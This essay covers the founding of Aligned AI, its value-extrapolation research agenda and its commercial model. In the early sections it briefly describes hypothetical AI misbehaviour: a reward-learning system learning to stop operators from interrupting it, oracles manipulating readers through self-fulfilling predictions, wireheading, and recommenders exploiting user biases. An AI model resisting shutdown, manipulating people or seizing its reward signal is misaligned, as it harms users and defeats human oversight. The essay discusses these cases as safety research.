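# The founding of Aligned AI by Rebecca Gorman and Stuart Armstrong

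## The founders and how the company was set up

Aligned AI is a small for-profit company in Oxford, England. It works on AI alignment, which means making AI systems pursue what their designers, their users and humanity want, including in situations nobody foresaw. Rebecca Gorman, a technologist with a business background, and Stuart Armstrong, a mathematician and philosopher, incorporated the company in December 2021 and announced it in February 2022. Armstrong left a research post at Oxford University to start the company.

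Gorman and Armstrong founded Aligned AI out of concern about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's prospects. In *We're Aligned AI, AMA*, a public question session from March 2022, Armstrong said the goal was to find alignment methods that scale and get them to whoever is developing powerful AI. That included developers other than the frontier labs (companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic that build the most capable models).

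Most of what is publicly known about Aligned AI's beginnings comes from its two founders. The UK company register records its date of incorporation and legal form. *Fortune* also published a short profile, which relies on Gorman's own account.

### Armstrong at the Future of Humanity Institute

Armstrong's former employer, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), was an Oxford research institute that studied the gravest dangers facing humanity and the range of its possible futures. The philosopher Nick Bostrom started it in 2005 with a small share of a gift of more than £70 million from James Martin, an IT entrepreneur. In *The Anti-Catastrophe League*, Ough (2025) describes an odd academic job, with temporary contracts and an ugly office building, but no teaching and less and less pressure to publish in the usual places. Bostrom liked polymaths and wanted people who could work on questions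 that had no settled method yet.

Armstrong's Oxford doctorate was in geometry, and a profile by LCFI, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, lists past work on computational biochemistry, decision theory and how the fact that we exist should affect our probability estimates. He also studied how a civilisation might spread between galaxies by dismantling the planet Mercury. He was at FHI for longer than the 2020 to 2022 fellowship listed in ReligionLink's *Stuart Armstrong*, a directory entry for journalists. Danaylov (2014), in *Stuart Armstrong*, introduced him as a research fellow there in May 2014. By then he had written *Smarter Than Us*, a popular book on AI.

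Much of Armstrong's work on AI safety sought to limit the harm a powerful system could do even if its designers had failed to give it the right goals. A system that learns from reward, and loses reward whenever an operator stops it, may learn to prevent the operator from stopping it. Armstrong worked with DeepMind on interruptibility, which involves training a system so that it has no incentive to do this. LCFI counts more than 100 media articles that mentioned the work. He also worked on low-impact AI, where designers penalise a system for changing the world more than its task requires.

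Then there were oracles, AI systems that do nothing except answer questions. An oracle sounds harmless, but its answers change what its readers do. If it earns reward for accurate predictions, it could profit from a prediction that brings about its own fulfilment. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017), which Armstrong co-wrote, offers two designs against this:

- The counterfactual oracle earns reward only on occasions when nobody reads its answer. The operators hide some answers, wait to see what happens, and score the hidden answers against events. An answer that people do read earns nothing, so the oracle gains nothing by manipulating them.
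- The low-bandwidth oracle can only choose from a limited set of permitted answers, which leaves it little room to compose a manipulative message.

Three years later, Armstrong and three colleagues proposed using chess to practise dealing with oracles, in *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2020). A player would get advice from an oracle far stronger at chess than either human player, without knowing whether the advice was meant to make them win or lose. The games would explore whether the player should listen at all, and whether it helps to ask questions or limit the length of the answers. The four thought the oracle approach was only moderately promising, though, and likely to work for a short time at best.

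None of these designs gives an AI a good account of what people want, and Armstrong also worked on why such an account is so hard to get. An AI cannot infer people's values from their behaviour alone, because behaviour depends on both what a person wants and how well they pursue it. Someone who loses a game of chess may have wanted to win and played badly, or wanted to lose and played well, and the moves would be identical. Observing more games does not help, because each new game fits both explanations. The AI also needs information from another source about how rational people are and where they go wrong.

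### Gorman, and how the two came to work together

Gorman was living in San Francisco when she heard Armstrong give a talk on this problem. She gave no date for the talk. She told Lev-Ram (2023), in *Meet Rebecca Gorman, whose company, Aligned AI, is trying to match up*, that the subject was controversial and "dear to both our hearts". By her account, their meeting led to an extensive research collaboration and eventually to the company.

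Gorman's background was in technology and business. In *Rebecca Gorman, co-founder of Aligned AI*, an interview with the university's entrepreneurship centre, EnSpire Oxford, she said that she grew up in Silicon Valley, met technologists from Xerox PARC (the laboratory behind much of the modern personal computer) at an early age, learned to program at eight and built her first AI some twenty years before the interview. She also said that she started small businesses as a child and, at fourteen, dreamed of reading about her entrepreneurial triumphs in *Forbes*. She later studied business, marketing, sales and philosophy, "both academically and experientially". This is her own account and includes few employers or dates, so it gives a better idea of her interests than of her career.

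The two had a joint paper out by September 2021, three months before they incorporated. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (Gorman and Armstrong, 2022) followed in the month of the launch and developed the subject of the talk further. In it, they argued that it is dangerous to teach an AI about human irrationality so that it can allow for people's mistakes when inferring their values from their behaviour. This approach is a natural response to the problem that behaviour alone may not reveal values.

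They separated three things an AI might learn about people: their values, their irrationalities, and their policy, meaning how they will act in a given situation. Knowledge of policy makes an AI more powerful whatever its goals, because it can predict the people it deals with. Knowledge of irrationalities lets it exploit them without giving them anything of value in return. For example, a viewer may want to learn history but have a weakness for cliffhangers. A recommendation system that has learned only what she wants must find her good history to keep her watching, but if it also learns about her weakness, it can use cliffhangers instead.

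Gorman and Armstrong built a model of a recommendation system and varied how much information it had about its users' biases, policy and values. They concluded that knowledge of irrationalities is more dangerous than knowledge of values, however powerful the AI is, and that an AI should therefore learn values directly. A real recommendation system might behave differently from their model. They also conceded that an AI learning human values will inevitably pick up some information about irrationality and behaviour, so their advice reduces the danger but does not remove it.

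The paper reflects both founders' interests. Armstrong had spent years studying how to infer values. EnSpire Oxford described Gorman's specialty as nearer-term threats where technology meets human behaviour. A recommendation system that exploits its users is one such threat. Gorman also worried about how alignment methods, once someone had them, would get into the AI systems people were building. She recalled occasionally asking Armstrong about this during their research, and said his answer covered only the big labs.

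### From incorporation to launch

*ALIGNED AI LIMITED*, the company's entry in the UK register at Companies House, gives its date of incorporation as 13 December 2021. Armstrong announced the company on 17 February 2022 in "Why I'm co-founding Aligned AI", posted on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for alignment researchers. From 1 to 4 March he took questions on the forum of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good and many of whom worry about AI. Gorman answered some of the questions, and Armstrong had said that Oliver Daniels-Koch might too.

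Armstrong's stated reasons for leaving FHI were about research. He had come to feel that the alignment problem was solvable, and when a reader of the announcement asked what had changed, he gave two reasons. First, his new focus, value extrapolation (extending a goal learned in familiar situations to new ones in a way people would accept), seemed to him central to alignment in a way his other approaches had not, so a single error would not make progress on it worthless. Second, he and Gorman had developed some of the key concepts, which he took as a sign that more progress was within reach. When a well-wisher thanked him for taking the risk, he replied that it was a risk, "but the reward is great".

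FHI closed on 16 April 2024, after 19 years, with a statement that referred to "increasing administrative headwinds" from Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy. Armstrong had left more than two years earlier, and the reasons he gave had nothing to do with the university. He does not seem to have left with ill feeling. During the question session, he listed FHI among the groups whose alignment research would help the company if it succeeded, and said the company's success would help them too.

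The founders' job titles were informal at first. Gorman is chief executive. Filan (2022) introduced Armstrong that September as the company's "head boffin", British slang for a scientist, in *18*, an episode of an interview podcast on AI safety. An undated profile from AI Speakers Agency, *Dr. Stuart Armstrong*, lists him as chief technology officer.

The titles fit how the two divided the work in public. Armstrong did most of the talking with other researchers, and when a reader of the announcement asked what it would cost to align a language model with 20 billion parameters, he referred the reader to Gorman. But they did not strictly separate the science from the business. EnSpire Oxford credits Gorman with co-developing the company's core technology, while the contributor page *Stuart Armstrong* on the OECD's AI policy site names him as the originator of value extrapolation.

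Their accounts of the founding also differ in emphasis. In his announcement, Armstrong started from a research problem that he thought he could now solve. Gorman told EnSpire Oxford that she started from a need, because AI had grown more dangerous over twenty years, and then asked what could make it safer and how to bring that to market. She described Armstrong as one of the impressive people the company had brought onto the team. The two accounts are compatible, and each founder may have been describing their own part.

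### Benefit corporation or ordinary company?

EA Forum's *Aligned AI*, an encyclopedia entry on the site where the question session took place, calls the company a benefit corporation. In many US states, this is a legal form for a for-profit company whose stated purposes include a public benefit. In Delaware, where many American start-ups incorporate, the directors of such a company must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of other people the company materially affects and the public benefit named in its charter. This duty is fairly weak, because directors have wide discretion over how to strike the balance and only shareholders can sue them over it.

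Companies House lists Aligned AI as a private limited company, the usual form for a small British business, with its registered office in Thame, a market town east of Oxford. The entry describes its business as software publishing and software development and does not mention research. In May 2024 it was listed as active and had filed accounts up to the end of 2022.

British law has no direct equivalent of the benefit corporation. Under section 172 of the Companies Act 2006, directors must act in the way they believe in good faith will best promote the company's success for the benefit of its shareholders. They must also consider employees, the community, the environment and the long term, but the shareholders come first. The closest British form is the community interest company, which must use its assets for a community purpose and can pay only limited dividends. Aligned AI Limited is not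 one, since its name would have to identify it as such. A cap on dividends would also have made it harder to raise money from investors.

The same section of the Act also lets a company adopt purposes other than the benefit of its shareholders, which its directors must then pursue. A British company that writes a public purpose into its articles of association, the document that sets its internal rules, can therefore resemble an American benefit corporation, perhaps with a stricter duty on its directors. When a reader of the announcement asked Armstrong whether Aligned AI was a UK or a US public-benefit corporation, he replied that it was "UK based currently" but did not say whether it had adopted such a purpose.

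So "benefit corporation" is best read as a description of what the founders intended. The distinction between intention and legal duty hardly matters while the people who control the shares care about existential risk, since directors who put safety ahead of profit are doing what their shareholders want. It would matter if outside investors gained control and wanted something else, because without a purpose clause in the articles, the directors would have a legal duty to promote the company's success for the benefit of those shareholders.

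## The research claim behind the company

The company depended on a claim about research. In the March 2022 question session, Armstrong wrote that a single core problem holds up work on AI safety: how to extend values from one context to another. He wrote that solving it is "necessary and almost sufficient for alignment". If he is right, a small company can achieve a great deal by working on that problem alone, but otherwise it has at best a useful tool for part of a larger problem.

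### What value extrapolation means

An AI learns its goal from a limited set of situations, such as labelled images or actions that people have rewarded. Two different goals can give the same score to everything in that set, so the training data can't be used to distinguish them, yet they may lead to very different behaviour in a new situation. Value extrapolation means extending the goal to the new situation in a way people would accept.

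Armstrong calls the breakdown that makes this necessary "model splintering". Designers state a goal in terms of features in the AI's model of the world, such as "person" or "happy". The model splinters when it changes so much that those features no longer work as they did. Armstrong gave Filan parallels from physics. Energy meant something slightly different after relativity, but the new concept clearly follows from the old one. Temperature split into at least two concepts, the quantity in physicists' equations and the feeling of being hot or cold. Small changes raise the same problem in an easier form, such as whether a car is still a car after a respray.

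By that interview, in September 2022, Armstrong was calling the programme concept extrapolation. The new name covers any concept, and value extrapolation is the part that deals with the concepts underlying people's values. That part is harder to judge because saying that someone has extended a value "well" is itself a value judgement, as Armstrong pointed out, and that judgement also has to hold up in the new situation.

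### Happy people and huskies

Suppose designers want a very powerful AI to preserve a world with happy people in it, and they explain this by showing it videos of happy people. The AI might conclude that it should make people happy, or that it should make more videos of happy people. The video goal fits the training better, because the AI saw only videos. An AI that keeps only the best-fitting goal will therefore fill the world with videos. This is a form of wireheading, where a system takes control of the signal meant to measure success and neglects the thing the signal measured.

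Armstrong wanted the AI to come up with the people goal as well as the video goal, and to pursue both. He did not expect it to pick the right one. He told Filan he strongly believed, but had not proved, that an AI with a good model of the world would find the people goal easily. The people goal fits the videos slightly less well than the video goal does, but far better than a goal about stock prices or the moons of Jupiter.

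An AI can pursue both goals by maximizing the sum of the logarithms of the two scores. Doubling the number of happy people then counts for as much as doubling the number of videos, however many there are of each. If the two take the same resources to produce, the AI does best by devoting half its resources to each, which wastes half on pointless videos but still makes people happy.

This gets worse as the list of candidate goals grows. If there are a thousand equally weighted candidates and only one is about happy people, that one gets a thousandth of the resources. A reader of Armstrong's work on the example raised much the same objection, that a rich model of the world allows exponentially many hypotheses, so the weight on happy people would be exponentially small. Another reader replied that there would also be exponentially many versions of the happy-people goal. The first reader accepted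 this only where the extra detail in the model has no bearing on happiness. So the AI needs a short list of sensible candidates, which is much harder to produce than a list of everything that fits.

The company started on a version it could test. *What is Aligned AI / Stuart Armstrong working on?*, an outside summary, describes an image classifier that learns to tell lions from huskies. Every lion in its training images stands in a desert, and every husky stands in snow, so the classifier can label them all correctly by looking at either the animal or only the background. A picture of a husky on sand is out of distribution, meaning that it differs in kind from the training data. The animal rule gives "husky" for this picture, while the background rule gives "lion". An ordinary classifier has learned one rule, or some mixture of the two, and gives its answer with no sign that anything is wrong.

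Aligned AI's plan had two steps:

1. Generate the different goals or rules that fit the training data but come apart outside it.
2. Choose among them safely.

In the husky case, the first step should produce both classifiers. They disagree about the husky on sand, which shows that the training did not determine which classifier to use, and a person can choose between them with one label. The summary also mentions ways of choosing that need no label. The system could act conservatively across all the candidates, defer to people more generally, or automatically discard goals that involve wireheading, deception or killing everyone. Armstrong gave 40% odds that a formula could define wireheading clearly enough to exclude it.

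Armstrong told Filan that asking a human, which many people took to be the plan, was a stopgap for current systems and would not work in the end. He thought the harder job was getting the right goal onto the AI's list of candidates. If an AI was hesitating between happy people and videos of happy people, he thought most of the problem was already solved.

Experiments had taught him that an AI must use its wider experience of the world to narrow down which features are worth separating. In one experiment, the images showed a handwritten zero above another zero, or a one above another one. A person sees two features, the top digit and the bottom digit. A computer could use hundreds, since the upper left curve of one zero is enough to identify the image. The labels do not show which of these features are worth separating, but unlabelled images do. If many of them show a zero above a one, then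 the top and bottom digits are the features to separate.

### The argument and its premises

The technical case for the company comes down to four premises:

1. An aligned AI must extend values well. Nobody can define "flourishing" precisely enough to cover every future a powerful AI could bring about, and nobody can supply training examples of them all.
2. An AI that extends values well is almost aligned, because it can draw the right conclusions from imperfect human data.
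3. Few researchers work on the problem, in mainstream AI or in AI safety.
4. The problem is tractable, and the founders had already worked out key concepts.

If all four hold, effort spent on value extrapolation should do more good than effort spent on most other alignment research.

The claim of necessity is the strongest of these, and readers of the launch announcement mostly did not address it. Armstrong connected it to a warning from Nate Soares, another alignment researcher, that an AI's capabilities may at some point generalise much more easily than its goals. An AI becomes more capable partly by improving its model of the world. If the model changes while the goals keep their old definitions, Armstrong said, "this is going to go hideously wrong".

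But the argument shows only that an aligned AI must be able to extrapolate values, not that anyone must research this ability separately. One commenter on the announcement expected AI systems to tend towards a few general explanations rather than many shallow ones, and thought general explanations of human values would probably extend to unusual situations. The commenter also suggested collecting data on what people would want in extreme situations and training on it. If either idea is right, ordinary AI development could produce value extrapolation without a special programme.

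### Why "almost sufficient"?

Armstrong had spent years on methods that each solved part of the problem. *AI safety*, a set of slides from his time at FHI, lists oracles, interruptible AI, low-impact AI and several other methods, along with their flaws. A satisficer, for instance, aims only for a good enough result, but it may turn into a maximiser, since building a maximiser is one way to achieve that.

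The launch announcement argued that value extrapolation would make such methods viable. Low-impact AI is an example of how this could work. In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2017), Armstrong and Levinstein wanted a general definition of low impact that would work even for a powerful AI with a dangerous goal. But every action changes something, if only the movement of the air, so an AI forbidden to change anything could not act. "Low impact" therefore has to mean few changes of the kind that matter to people. An AI that extends concepts well could learn from examples which changes matter, and apply that in situations its designers never considered.

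Interruptibility has a similar gap, which Armstrong has illustrated with an AI that is perfectly indifferent to being switched off. Such an AI will not resist the off-button, but it might melt the button down to make a commemorative coin. People want an AI that respects the button's purpose, which requires it to extend a concept. This is why Armstrong expected solving 10% of the value extrapolation problem to bring more than 10% of the progress, because better value extrapolation would improve the other methods and many of them would improve value extrapolation. In *Value generalisation Theory of Change*, Armstrong (2026) still considered the problem vital to alignment, under yet another name.

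The word "almost" is a large qualification. Armstrong also welcomed progress on interpretability (working out what goes on inside a model) and inner alignment (getting a trained system to have the goal its designers trained it for). An AI could know exactly how people would extend their values and still pursue something else. Value extrapolation helps with this problem only if designers can also make the extended values the AI's goal.

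On the question of whose values to extend, Armstrong said the company wanted to find a solution acceptable to one given person first, then generalise from there. A commenter called this fragile, because combining different people's preferences runs into several impossibility results, and even checking that one set of preferences is consistent can be computationally intractable. Armstrong replied that in practice one can put everyone's preferences on a reasonable scale, add them up and maximise the total. He also said that some uses, such as low-impact AI, do not require combining people's values.

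This second reply is better. Choosing the scale decides how much each person's wishes count, so adding them up only moves the dispute to the choice of scale. The commenter also suspected that the same conflicts would appear within a single person whose values were extended far enough. Armstrong encouraged them to write the point up. He later conceded much of it to Filan, saying that huge contradictions are unsurprising when people formalise their values. He again proposed diminishing returns, which let an AI partly satisfy many values, but acknowledged that this fails when one value is the direct opposite of another.

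In the March 2022 session, a reader who claimed no expertise raised a more basic problem. The reader described an AI that learns people's preferences from rooms containing only a chessboard, then leaves those rooms. Even if the AI notices that everything has changed and alerts its operators, the reader argued, they cannot review all the new data or understand all the concepts it forms. The operators may also wrongly believe that their chessboard examples covered what matters morally. Armstrong answered that an AI that knows how fragile human values are will behave much more cautiously.

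The reader then asked what such an AI would do. It could act on the values it knows and risk harming the ones it doesn't, or it could wait, though there might always be more values to discover. Armstrong's remarks to Filan partly answer this, since the AI would act conservatively across its candidate values and would not depend on people to review everything. But this caution protects only the values already among those candidates.

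### Was the problem new, and neglected?

Armstrong conceded that value extrapolation overlaps with many established fields, including detecting unfamiliar inputs, transferring skills between tasks and learning a reward function from human judgements. He claimed that these fields were useful resources, but that the founders had to come up with most of the key concepts themselves. One commenter's best guess at the new method, posted in response to the announcement, was the known technique of training several models on the same data, treating disagreement between them as a sign of unfamiliar input, and then perhaps asking a human. The commenter thought this was promising, if it was the plan.

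It was close. The main difference is that the company wanted to produce models that disagree in useful ways, whereas models trained separately on lions and huskies may all learn the same easy cue. Producing such disagreement is a real research problem, but a narrower one than the claim of neglect suggests.

Another commenter asked how this differed from coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, a proposal by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Under CEV, an AI would do what people would want if they knew more, thought better and had more self-control. The commenter thought that extrapolating human values correctly was practically the definition of CEV, and asked what progress the last decade had brought. The confusion was understandable, because *Value Extrapolation*, an encyclopedia entry by pedrochaves and TerminalAwareness on the forum LessWrong, defines the term as an account of what human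 values would be under "ideal circumstances", which is very nearly CEV.

Armstrong answered that CEV extrapolates the person. It requires someone to describe an idealised human, then adopts the values that human would have. He had criticised this approach because the idealising might go badly wrong. Value extrapolation instead extends features and concepts from one model of the world to another, and it can begin without any knowledge of human psychology, or even that humans exist. It can therefore help an AI connect a word such as "happy" with what it stands for, a connection that CEV has to take for granted. The commenter accepted that only the names were similar.

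The distinction holds for generating candidates, since nothing in the husky example involves an idealised person. It is weaker for choosing among them. One of the options Armstrong listed for Filan was to idealise human feedback in whatever way people themselves would consider an idealisation, which brings back much of CEV.

### Is it tractable?

The sharpest complaint about the announcement came from a reader who knew Armstrong's earlier work and had voted the post down. The reader wrote that the post implied something had made alignment look solvable but never said what. They would have welcomed a plain statement that he had some good ideas and wanted to build a business on them. Armstrong said he was optimistic because the problem felt central and the founders had found key concepts, but neither reason is a result that anyone else could check. By September the company had published a benchmark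 in which faces and printed words do not always go together, just as animals and backgrounds do not always go together. Armstrong told Filan that the company had yet to write up its method.

Armstrong also pointed out that people extend their values to new cases. The men who held it self-evident "that all men are created equal" did not intend to give women the vote, yet that idea led fairly directly to the suffragettes. A commenter on the announcement doubted that this proves much, arguing that people extend values tolerably well when they live among others like themselves, when they benefit from cooperating, and when those who go badly wrong tend to lose power. An extremely powerful AI, the commenter argued, might face none of those checks. Armstrong replied that he put little weight on the human example except as something to investigate, and that researchers might be able to reproduce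 the social conditions if those turn out to matter.

Filan pressed him on a stranger difficulty, which is that the world is always in a state no AI has seen before. For example, the Bitcoin blockchain, a public record of transactions, gets longer nearly every day. All the evidence so far fits both the goal of a high bank balance and the goal of a high balance until the blockchain reaches a certain length and a low one afterwards. Once it reaches that length, the two goals are opposites, so an AI cannot partly satisfy both.

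Armstrong answered that the second goal is more complicated, that no other human value behaves like it, and that people would reject it if asked. He also argued that strange extensions cancel out, because for every goal that reverses there is another that doubles in strength. Filan objected that a goal and its opposite average to zero, and asked how the AI would know which extensions are strange. Armstrong compared this to the problem of induction, where any finite evidence fits infinitely many theories. He appealed to simplicity and to what is known about human values as a starting point. This reply is reasonable, and scientists manage with something similar, but it means the AI must already know something about human values before it can extend them.

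Researchers still disagree about how much structure human values have. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) addresses a closely related problem. People care about far more than their behaviour can show, so an AI must predict the rest from a limited sample. De Font-Reaulx argues that this is solvable because human values have a rational structure that generates them, which allows an AI to infer some values from others. Armstrong was less confident that such a structure exists. He told Filan that human value has no true essence to find, and that there is therefore no theory showing that extrapolation must succeed or that it must fail. He regarded the difficulty of extrapolation as a question for experiment.

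That leaves the question of how anyone would know they had succeeded, which a commenter put to him under the announcement. Armstrong first said that confidence would come from understanding the inside of the algorithm and proving theorems about it, and not from behaviour alone. The commenter asked what the inside should look like. In reply, he compared the problem to asking NASA in 1968 how it would know it had solved the moon landing. Engineers could point to solved sub-problems, known physics and plans for likely contingencies, and others could try to find holes in the plan. For value extrapolation, he listed six kinds of evidence:

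- It works wherever a full test is possible, for example when an AI runs a school successfully from a list of moral principles.
- It works on the testable parts of more complicated situations.
- There are models of how it behaves in extreme situations, with strong arguments that those models are correct.
- Researchers understand the theory much better and are confident in it.
- People have tried hard to break the method and failed.
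- Inspection of the AI's internals shows what the designers expect to see.

The commenter did not find Armstrong's list very novel, since most alignment researchers already aim for good behaviour under testing and for a view of the internals. The commenter wrote that real progress on the models and the theory would be new, but that it looked about as hard as understanding how machine learning generalises at all. Armstrong agreed that the list was not very novel. He said he was describing the mix of theory and practice that convinces people of any new approach, and that alignment would need much more rigour, though also speed.

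The moon comparison is weakest on these items. In 1968 NASA had not yet landed a person on the Moon, but it had landed uncrewed probes there and could rely on well-tested laws of physics. Armstrong had a mathematical framework for model splintering, which he told Filan was general enough to describe any change of concepts. Because it was so general, he could easily construct cases where extrapolation succeeds and cases where it fails, and the framework did not show which kind of case human values are.

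## The case for a for-profit company

Even a complete solution to value extrapolation would do little good if nobody built it into their AI. The founders' case for a business starts from their claim at the launch that distributing alignment methods, and not just creating them, is critical to aligning powerful AI. Frontier labs may adopt a good method unprompted, but other developers will not. A company can reach those developers as customers, because a method that helps AI cope with new situations is worth paying for even in today's limited systems. It can also hire talented people who would otherwise take well-paid jobs elsewhere and donate part of their pay.

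### "But what about everybody else?"

During their research together, Gorman would ask Armstrong how alignment methods would get into the AI people were building. He would answer that DeepMind, OpenAI and similar labs would build them in, and she would reply, "But what about everybody else?" In the question session that Armstrong opened in March 2022, she described Aligned AI as the answer to that question.

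A safe system at one lab does not stop another developer from building a dangerous one. The launch announcement therefore set the target of having alignment in use "throughout the algorithmic world before anyone develops AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can). Armstrong admitted that capabilities might rise fast enough to produce a superintelligence before the company's work was ready.

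How much "everybody else" matters depends on who can build dangerous AI. If only a few labs can ever afford to, Armstrong's original answer was nearly sufficient, because persuading those labs is almost all that is needed. His answer was insufficient if others catch up or modify a model that a lab has released.

Alignment methods also may not need a company to sell them. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, began as research at OpenAI and DeepMind. The researchers published it, and developers across the industry adopted it because it made their chatbots more useful. Developers don't have that reason to adopt a method that helps only in rare situations or only in much more powerful systems. Someone may have to promote such a method, but its lack of immediate benefit also makes it hard to sell.

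### Alignment as a service

The founders planned to sell alignment methods to companies that run limited AI systems, before far more powerful AI exists. They called this alignment as a service. They argued in their announcement that value extrapolation "scales down as well as up". A business with an image classifier or a recommendation system does not want the system to misbehave when it encounters something new, and would like it to become cautious and ask for guidance when its instructions are ambiguous.

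The founders planned to start with research. When part of it worked, they would ask whether they could sell that part responsibly, without advancing AI capabilities at the expense of safety, and if so, they would add it to the product. Their intended customers included technology companies that had to meet legal requirements on fairness or robustness. The founders expected to revise the plan as results came in and commercial opportunities arose.

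In the question session, one reader asked whether this depended on governments passing the right laws, and why companies would buy the product without them. Gorman answered that regulation was only one of the ways unsafe AI costs companies money. They also pay for public relations and legal settlements when things go wrong, and they like to reduce their expenses as well as make a profit.

She compared the product to computer-aided design (CAD) software for skyscrapers and bridges. Engineers would find such software useful even without regulation, she said, because they like building things that don't fall down. The company was starting with the AI equivalent of the principles that let civil engineers safely build taller skyscrapers and longer bridges, and would later build them into its own version of CAD software.

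The comparison works well for ordinary failures. If a bank's AI wrongly turns down thousands of customers, the bank pays for it, so it can work out how much to spend on a tool that prevents this. The comparison works less well in two respects. Companies pay settlements because courts hold them liable, so Gorman's example still relies on law, even if not on AI regulation. CAD software also sells because it makes drawing faster, which engineers notice every day, whereas a safety tool's benefit may be apparent only when something would otherwise have gone wrong.

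The biggest difference is who pays for the damage. A company that builds a bad bridge can expect to pay for much of it, but no company could pay for a catastrophe that killed everyone. Companies therefore have little financial reason to buy the last and most important part of the protection. Customers in the market Gorman described would pay for robustness, and the founders had to hope that the same methods would also work against existential risk.

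Others made a similar commercial bet at the time. Plural, an investment firm, explained its partner Ian Hogarth's investment in Conjecture, another alignment startup, by saying that people would prefer safer and more aligned models, other things being equal, so alignment would probably become a key feature of advanced AI. But if buyers choose models partly for their alignment, the companies that build the models have a reason to do the alignment themselves, and an outside supplier needs a method that those companies can't easily match.

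### Doubts about the product

A commenter on the launch announcement liked the general approach but worried that the founders would get distracted by the problems of immediate deployment and make less progress on those specific to AGI. The commenter was inclined to trust their judgement, and neither founder replied to the worry. Gorman's remark that the company was starting with research addresses it only for the period before there are customers. A small company with paying customers has to fix the problems they complain about, and few of those problems will concern superintelligence.

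Another commenter wondered how far a solution for superhuman AI could produce spin-offs for weaker systems. To the commenter, aligning a superhuman AI seemed to require working out the full set of human values, which an image classifier doesn't need, although the extrapolation part might still be relevant. Armstrong replied only to the commenter's offer to help with the research.

Conversely, a product that works on limited systems may not carry over to powerful ones. Thomas and Eli (2022), in *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why*, liked the company's focus on unfamiliar situations, which Thomas considered one of the hard parts of alignment. Thomas thought the method might suit an AI that explicitly selects its goal, but he could not see how to use it to give goals to a deep learning system trained end to end. If he was right, sales to today's companies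 could fund the research and build a reputation, but they would not produce a safeguard that works on later, more powerful systems.

The most detailed commercial advice came from a reader who suggested selling alignment as part of a package of "trustworthy AI services" that also covered bias, privacy and other mainstream concerns. Companies already paid for help with these, so Aligned AI would only have to convince them that it was the best provider. Sharing algorithms with outsiders carries legal costs and a risk of leaks, so a company has reason to use one supplier instead of several. Competition from such a package might also push existing AI ethics consultancies to offer alignment, which would spread it further than Aligned AI could alone.

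The reader added that selling alignment might be as much a problem of persuasion as of technology, and advised hiring people who knew sales, marketing and the regulations customers faced. Someone else proposed a partnership with an established consultancy, so that Aligned AI could focus on what it did best. In brief, friendly replies, the company agreed and said it would think about the ideas. Another reader was curious how alignment as a service would compare with what general IT consultancies sold, and the company replied only "Bedankt!", Dutch for "thanks".

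The founders also did not say in public what they could already align. The reader who asked the price of aligning a 20-billion-parameter language model had also asked for examples of AI systems the company could align at the time. Armstrong referred the reader to Gorman, which left both questions open. This is normal for a newly launched company, but it means the claim that businesses would pay for value extrapolation rested at launch on an analogy rather than on any customer.

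### Hiring people who would otherwise earn and donate

Gorman gave a second reason for choosing a company over a charity. Many talented people who worry about the world's biggest problems choose "earning to give", taking well-paid jobs so they can donate much of their salary. She wanted such people to be able to earn well at Aligned AI while working directly on alignment.

This works once the company makes money. Until then, investors pay the salaries, and shares in a startup usually end up worthless. Someone who wants to donate reliably will do better working at a bank. The offer appeals more to someone who would accept some financial risk to do the research themselves, but that person might also have joined a charity that paid decently.

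Readers saw another recruiting advantage in the company's location. One wrote that it is difficult enough to ask successful people to take on a very hard problem without also asking them to move to the San Francisco Bay Area. A second reader retorted that Oxford had the same high taxes, expensive housing and street crime. In the small argument that followed, one participant pointed out that rents in San Francisco were more than twice as high. Armstrong also promised internships for aspiring safety researchers.

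### Other routes to AI developers in 2022

Armstrong did not see the other alignment groups as rivals. He expected progress by any group, his old employer FHI included, to make the task easier for the rest, and he described four others:

- The Alignment Research Center (ARC) was trying to get an AI to reveal what it knows but has no reason to tell people.
- Redwood Research was aligning systems that work with text, and hoped to scale up from there.
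- Anthropic was working on many smaller, interlocking problems.
- The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) was studying fundamental questions, such as how an AI should reason about logical facts it is unsure of.

Aligned AI would solve value extrapolation and treat most other problems as applications of it, with much of MIRI's work as the main exception.

The groups' research may have been complementary, but they had different ideas about how it would reach the people building AI. Thomas and Eli estimated the staff numbers below in August 2022.

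| Organisation | Form and main source of money | Staff | Intended route to AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned AI | For-profit; investors, then customers | 2–5 researchers | Sell alignment methods to companies that use AI |
| ARC | Nonprofit; grants and donations | 3 researchers | Publish methods and tests for labs to adopt |
| Redwood Research | Nonprofit; grants and donations | 12–15 research staff | Develop methods on language models for labs to adopt |
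| Conjecture | For-profit; venture capital | About 20 | Fund research through products and investment, and share it selectively |
| Anthropic | Public-benefit corporation; private investors | About 35 technical staff | Build the methods into its own models |

The two nonprofits depended on the labs to build in good methods, the answer that had failed to satisfy Gorman. At ARC, for example, Beth Barnes was developing a test of how close a language model is to being able to seek power successfully, so that a lab could know whether it was safe to make the model bigger. Thomas thought that even if the test worked, it would be difficult to get labs to slow down because of it. A nonprofit can publish a warning but cannot make a lab act on it. A supplier such as Aligned AI has no more authority, since its customers can stop buying.

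Anthropic avoided this problem for its own models because it both did the safety research and trained the AI. But this required building frontier AI, which was far more expensive. By April 2022 it had raised about $700 million, most of it in a single round led by Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed that November. Other developers could learn from Anthropic's papers, though Thomas would have preferred it to publish less, because the research also helped people build more capable AI.

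The closest match to Aligned AI was Conjecture, a for-profit alignment startup in London that announced itself in April 2022, two months after Aligned AI, and had raised about $10 million in venture capital. Conjecture wrote that having products on the market would let it attract investment quickly while staying free to expand its research, and that wide appeal to investors would let it choose ones who supported its mission. Its products were meant to fund its research, whereas Gorman and Armstrong saw selling their product as the way to make other people's AI safer. Conjecture also kept its research private by default and reviewed each piece before sharing it, which would be an odd policy for a company set up to distribute alignment methods.

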